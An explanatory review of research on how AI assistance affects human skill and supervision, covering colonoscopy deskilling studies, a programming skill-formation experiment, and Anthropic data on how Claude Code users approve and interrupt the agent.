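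Operators who have to take over from automation often perform worse than they would have without it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. They may have lost skill over months or years without practice. They may also have stopped paying attention and lost track of the situation within minutes. Even a highly skilled operator can take over badly in that state. Extra practice would help with lost skill, but operators could still stop paying attention.

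A clinician who looks at a decision aid's answer before forming her own may get little practice at reading images, even though she still makes every decision.

Her trust could stay perfectly calibrated while her skill declined. Suppose again that the software is right 80% of the time, that its mistakes are unrelated to hers, and that she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. At first she is right 90% of the time on her own, so she rightly keeps her own answer whenever they disagree. Some years later she is right only 70% of the time on her own. She now rightly follows the software whenever they disagree, so she is right 80% of the time and her patients receive twice as many wrong diagnoses as before.

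### Colonoscopies without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. A trial at these centres switched the software on for some days and off for others, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the roughly three months before and after the software arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, while doctors were getting used to it.

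Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations before the change (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

The study was observational, though, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have searched faster. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

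They also had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when doctors inspect the bowel. Zhou (2025) raises the same problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* and adds that it isn't clear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

The results of the later examinations with AI are also puzzling. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. In a previous randomised trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, so with unchanged patients and skill we might expect about 34%. Perhaps the doctors had become worse at searching even with help, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may instead have exaggerated the software's benefit, because the doctors in them had also become worse at working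 without it.

The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as would happen if their early results were partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

Even if the fall was real, it may have come from reduced attention rather than lost skill. Three months seems a short time to undo decades of practice. Doctors who had grown used to marks on the screen may have searched less actively on the days without them. An eye-tracking experiment that the researchers cite found that doctors moved their eyes less when they used such software. If so, the problem might disappear quickly once the doctors stopped expecting help.

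In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". When software reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus more on other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish study didn't measure whether doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as a way of generating hypotheses and call for better trials.

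### What happens when the software is removed?

*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on clinicians' unaided performance after using AI. But there are others, with more reassuring results. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) measuring 5 millimetres or more.

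| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had changed significantly from the first phase to the last. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software but showed no clear sign of having learned from it.

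Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors in their own study had stopped using it. If the Polish result was real, the effect may be temporary. A temporary effect would fit the explanation about attention better than the one about skill.

However, the Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range runs from roughly 23%, which would be a drop almost as large as the Polish one, up to roughly 31%, which would be a rise. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. A comparison group that never used AI would have helped show whether it did.

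*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues of over 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not decline after the software arrived, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. But the study took place at a single centre, and the research team included developers of the software.

Together, these studies give little reason to think that experienced doctors quickly lose their ability to find growths. They are less informative about what happens over a whole career, or to doctors who have never worked without AI.

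### Learning with an assistant

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They gave 52 programmers at most 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested how well they understood the library's concepts, read code and found errors in it.

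According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, people who had used AI scored 50% on average, while those who hadn't scored 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's average was about a quarter lower, not "17% lower" as reports often describe it. If AI made no difference, there would be about a 1% chance of a gap this large. People with AI weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

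Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them by themselves. That matters for oversight, since someone who supervises AI-written code has to be able to find its mistakes.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. People who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%, while those who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. People who handed over the whole task finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but averaged 39%. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their errors had the lowest average, 24%, and were also the slowest.

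These differences are a weaker basis for advice than the main result, because people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks good questions about concepts might have scored well anyway. The researchers also sorted about 26 people into six patterns, so each average comes from about four people.

The experiment has other limits. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what people remembered a month later. Participants had instructions to finish as fast as possible, which probably encouraged delegation. Complete beginners might respond differently, since more than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ (2026) calls them mostly junior. The experiment used a chat assistant from 2024, which involves its user much more than a current agent that does the whole job. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small study of such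 an agent, where people who delegated more understood less of the result.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. It examines a pattern in their practice records that seems to reflect AI use. Users who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly, unless they were linked to the teams of two major international contests. Serious competitors may use AI to practise more effectively, while others use it to avoid practising. But people who were losing interest might also have turned to AI, so AI may not have caused the slower progress.

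*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Experiments can test what people can do without AI, but only on small groups. AI companies have records of millions of users, but these show only what people produce with AI. A firm's output could rise for years without anyone noticing that its new employees can't check any of it.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

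Control also changes with experience. The largest body of evidence is about AI agents, which, unlike decision aids, take actions such as editing files and running commands. But when an agent asks permission to act, its user faces the same kind of decision as a clinician reading a recommendation.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40%.

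Users can also stop the agent while it works. People with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise rather than supervising less. Instead of approving each action, they let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. The conclusion is plausible, and the change could even be an improvement. A programmer who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands may stop reading them, and would do better to save her attention for the few that matter.

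The other reading is that people become complacent. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) uses Anthropic's data to argue that approving permission requests has become automatic, since users approved 97% of individual commands. The newsletter Resilient Cyber puts the rate at 93%. Neither figure shows whether users were paying attention.

Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 20 of the requests are harmful. A careful user rejects 18 of the harmful requests and 12 harmless ones. A careless user rejects 30 requests at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careless user will usually stop at most one harmful action.

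The rise in interruptions is also inconclusive. Someone who approves every action automatically has no chance to reject one beforehand, so she has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Her interruption rate would rise even if she objected no more often than before. Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs. If a beginner's turns contain 10 actions each and an expert's contain 20, interrupting 5% of the beginner's turns means one interruption per 200 actions, while interrupting 9% of the expert's means one per 222. The expert would then be interrupting slightly less often per action.

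Users also often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The experienced users may also be a different group of people from the new users. The data on experience cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study in February 2026 was using Claude Code about five times a day. People so keen to use it may have trusted it from the start, rather than coming to trust it through practice.

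To separate the two readings, researchers would need to know which of the agent's actions were wrong. They could have independent experts judge a sample of actions, then compare how many of the wrong ones new and experienced users stopped and how quickly they did so. For a more controlled test, they could plant harmless errors in the agent's work, with users' consent, and follow the same people for a year. If experienced users are monitoring well, they should catch at least as many errors as they did as beginners. Complacent users would catch fewer, even if they interrupted more often. Researchers could also test participants' programming without AI at the beginning and end of the year, because people may keep paying attention but lose the ability to recognise a mistake.

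Anthropic was also measuring its own product, and it benefits commercially if customers believe that giving agents more freedom is safe. It disclosed several limits, including that Claude itself classified the reasons for interruptions and that privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand. No outsider has comparable data, so nobody can yet check the company's interpretation independently.

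Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so intervening less often may have been the right response. Judging this again depends on knowing how many mistakes got through.

Users' control now depends partly on the agent stopping to ask them questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Users who wait for these questions are trusting the agent to recognise when it is uncertain. The questions are useful if they come at the right moments, but Anthropic warns that they may not.

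The figures also describe a product that has since changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August 2026, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In this mode, an automated classifier checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. A beginner on these plans therefore starts with less step-by-step control than many experienced users had in February, before having a chance to learn when the agent fails. Future data on how often people use auto mode will be weaker evidence of trust, because many people never change a default.

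### Can practice without AI protect skill?

The most common proposal is regular practice without the aid. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and to separately track doctors' results with and without it, which would at least reveal a decline. But none of the studies above tested whether occasional sessions without AI preserve skill. The Norwegian trial comes closest, because its doctors did as well after the software was removed as before it was introduced, but no group kept the software for comparison.

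Making people decide before they see the advice should also give them practice. Spillner and colleagues tested this in a single session and measured only what people did with the advice, so its effect on skill is unknown.

The strongest evidence supports learning a new task by hand, because it comes from an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. The experiment doesn't show how much practice by hand people need, or whether they keep the skill once they use AI every day. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence for learning with AI instead, as doctors who trained with it did better colonoscopies later. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

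Practising without AI on real patients can also harm them. In Norway, the software made no clear difference to experienced doctors' results, so they could probably have switched it off without harming anyone. Less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software and 39.5% with it. These doctors have the most left to learn, but their patients would also be harmed most if they practised without it. Doctors could avoid this harm by practising on recorded or simulated examinations, if the skill carries over to real ones.
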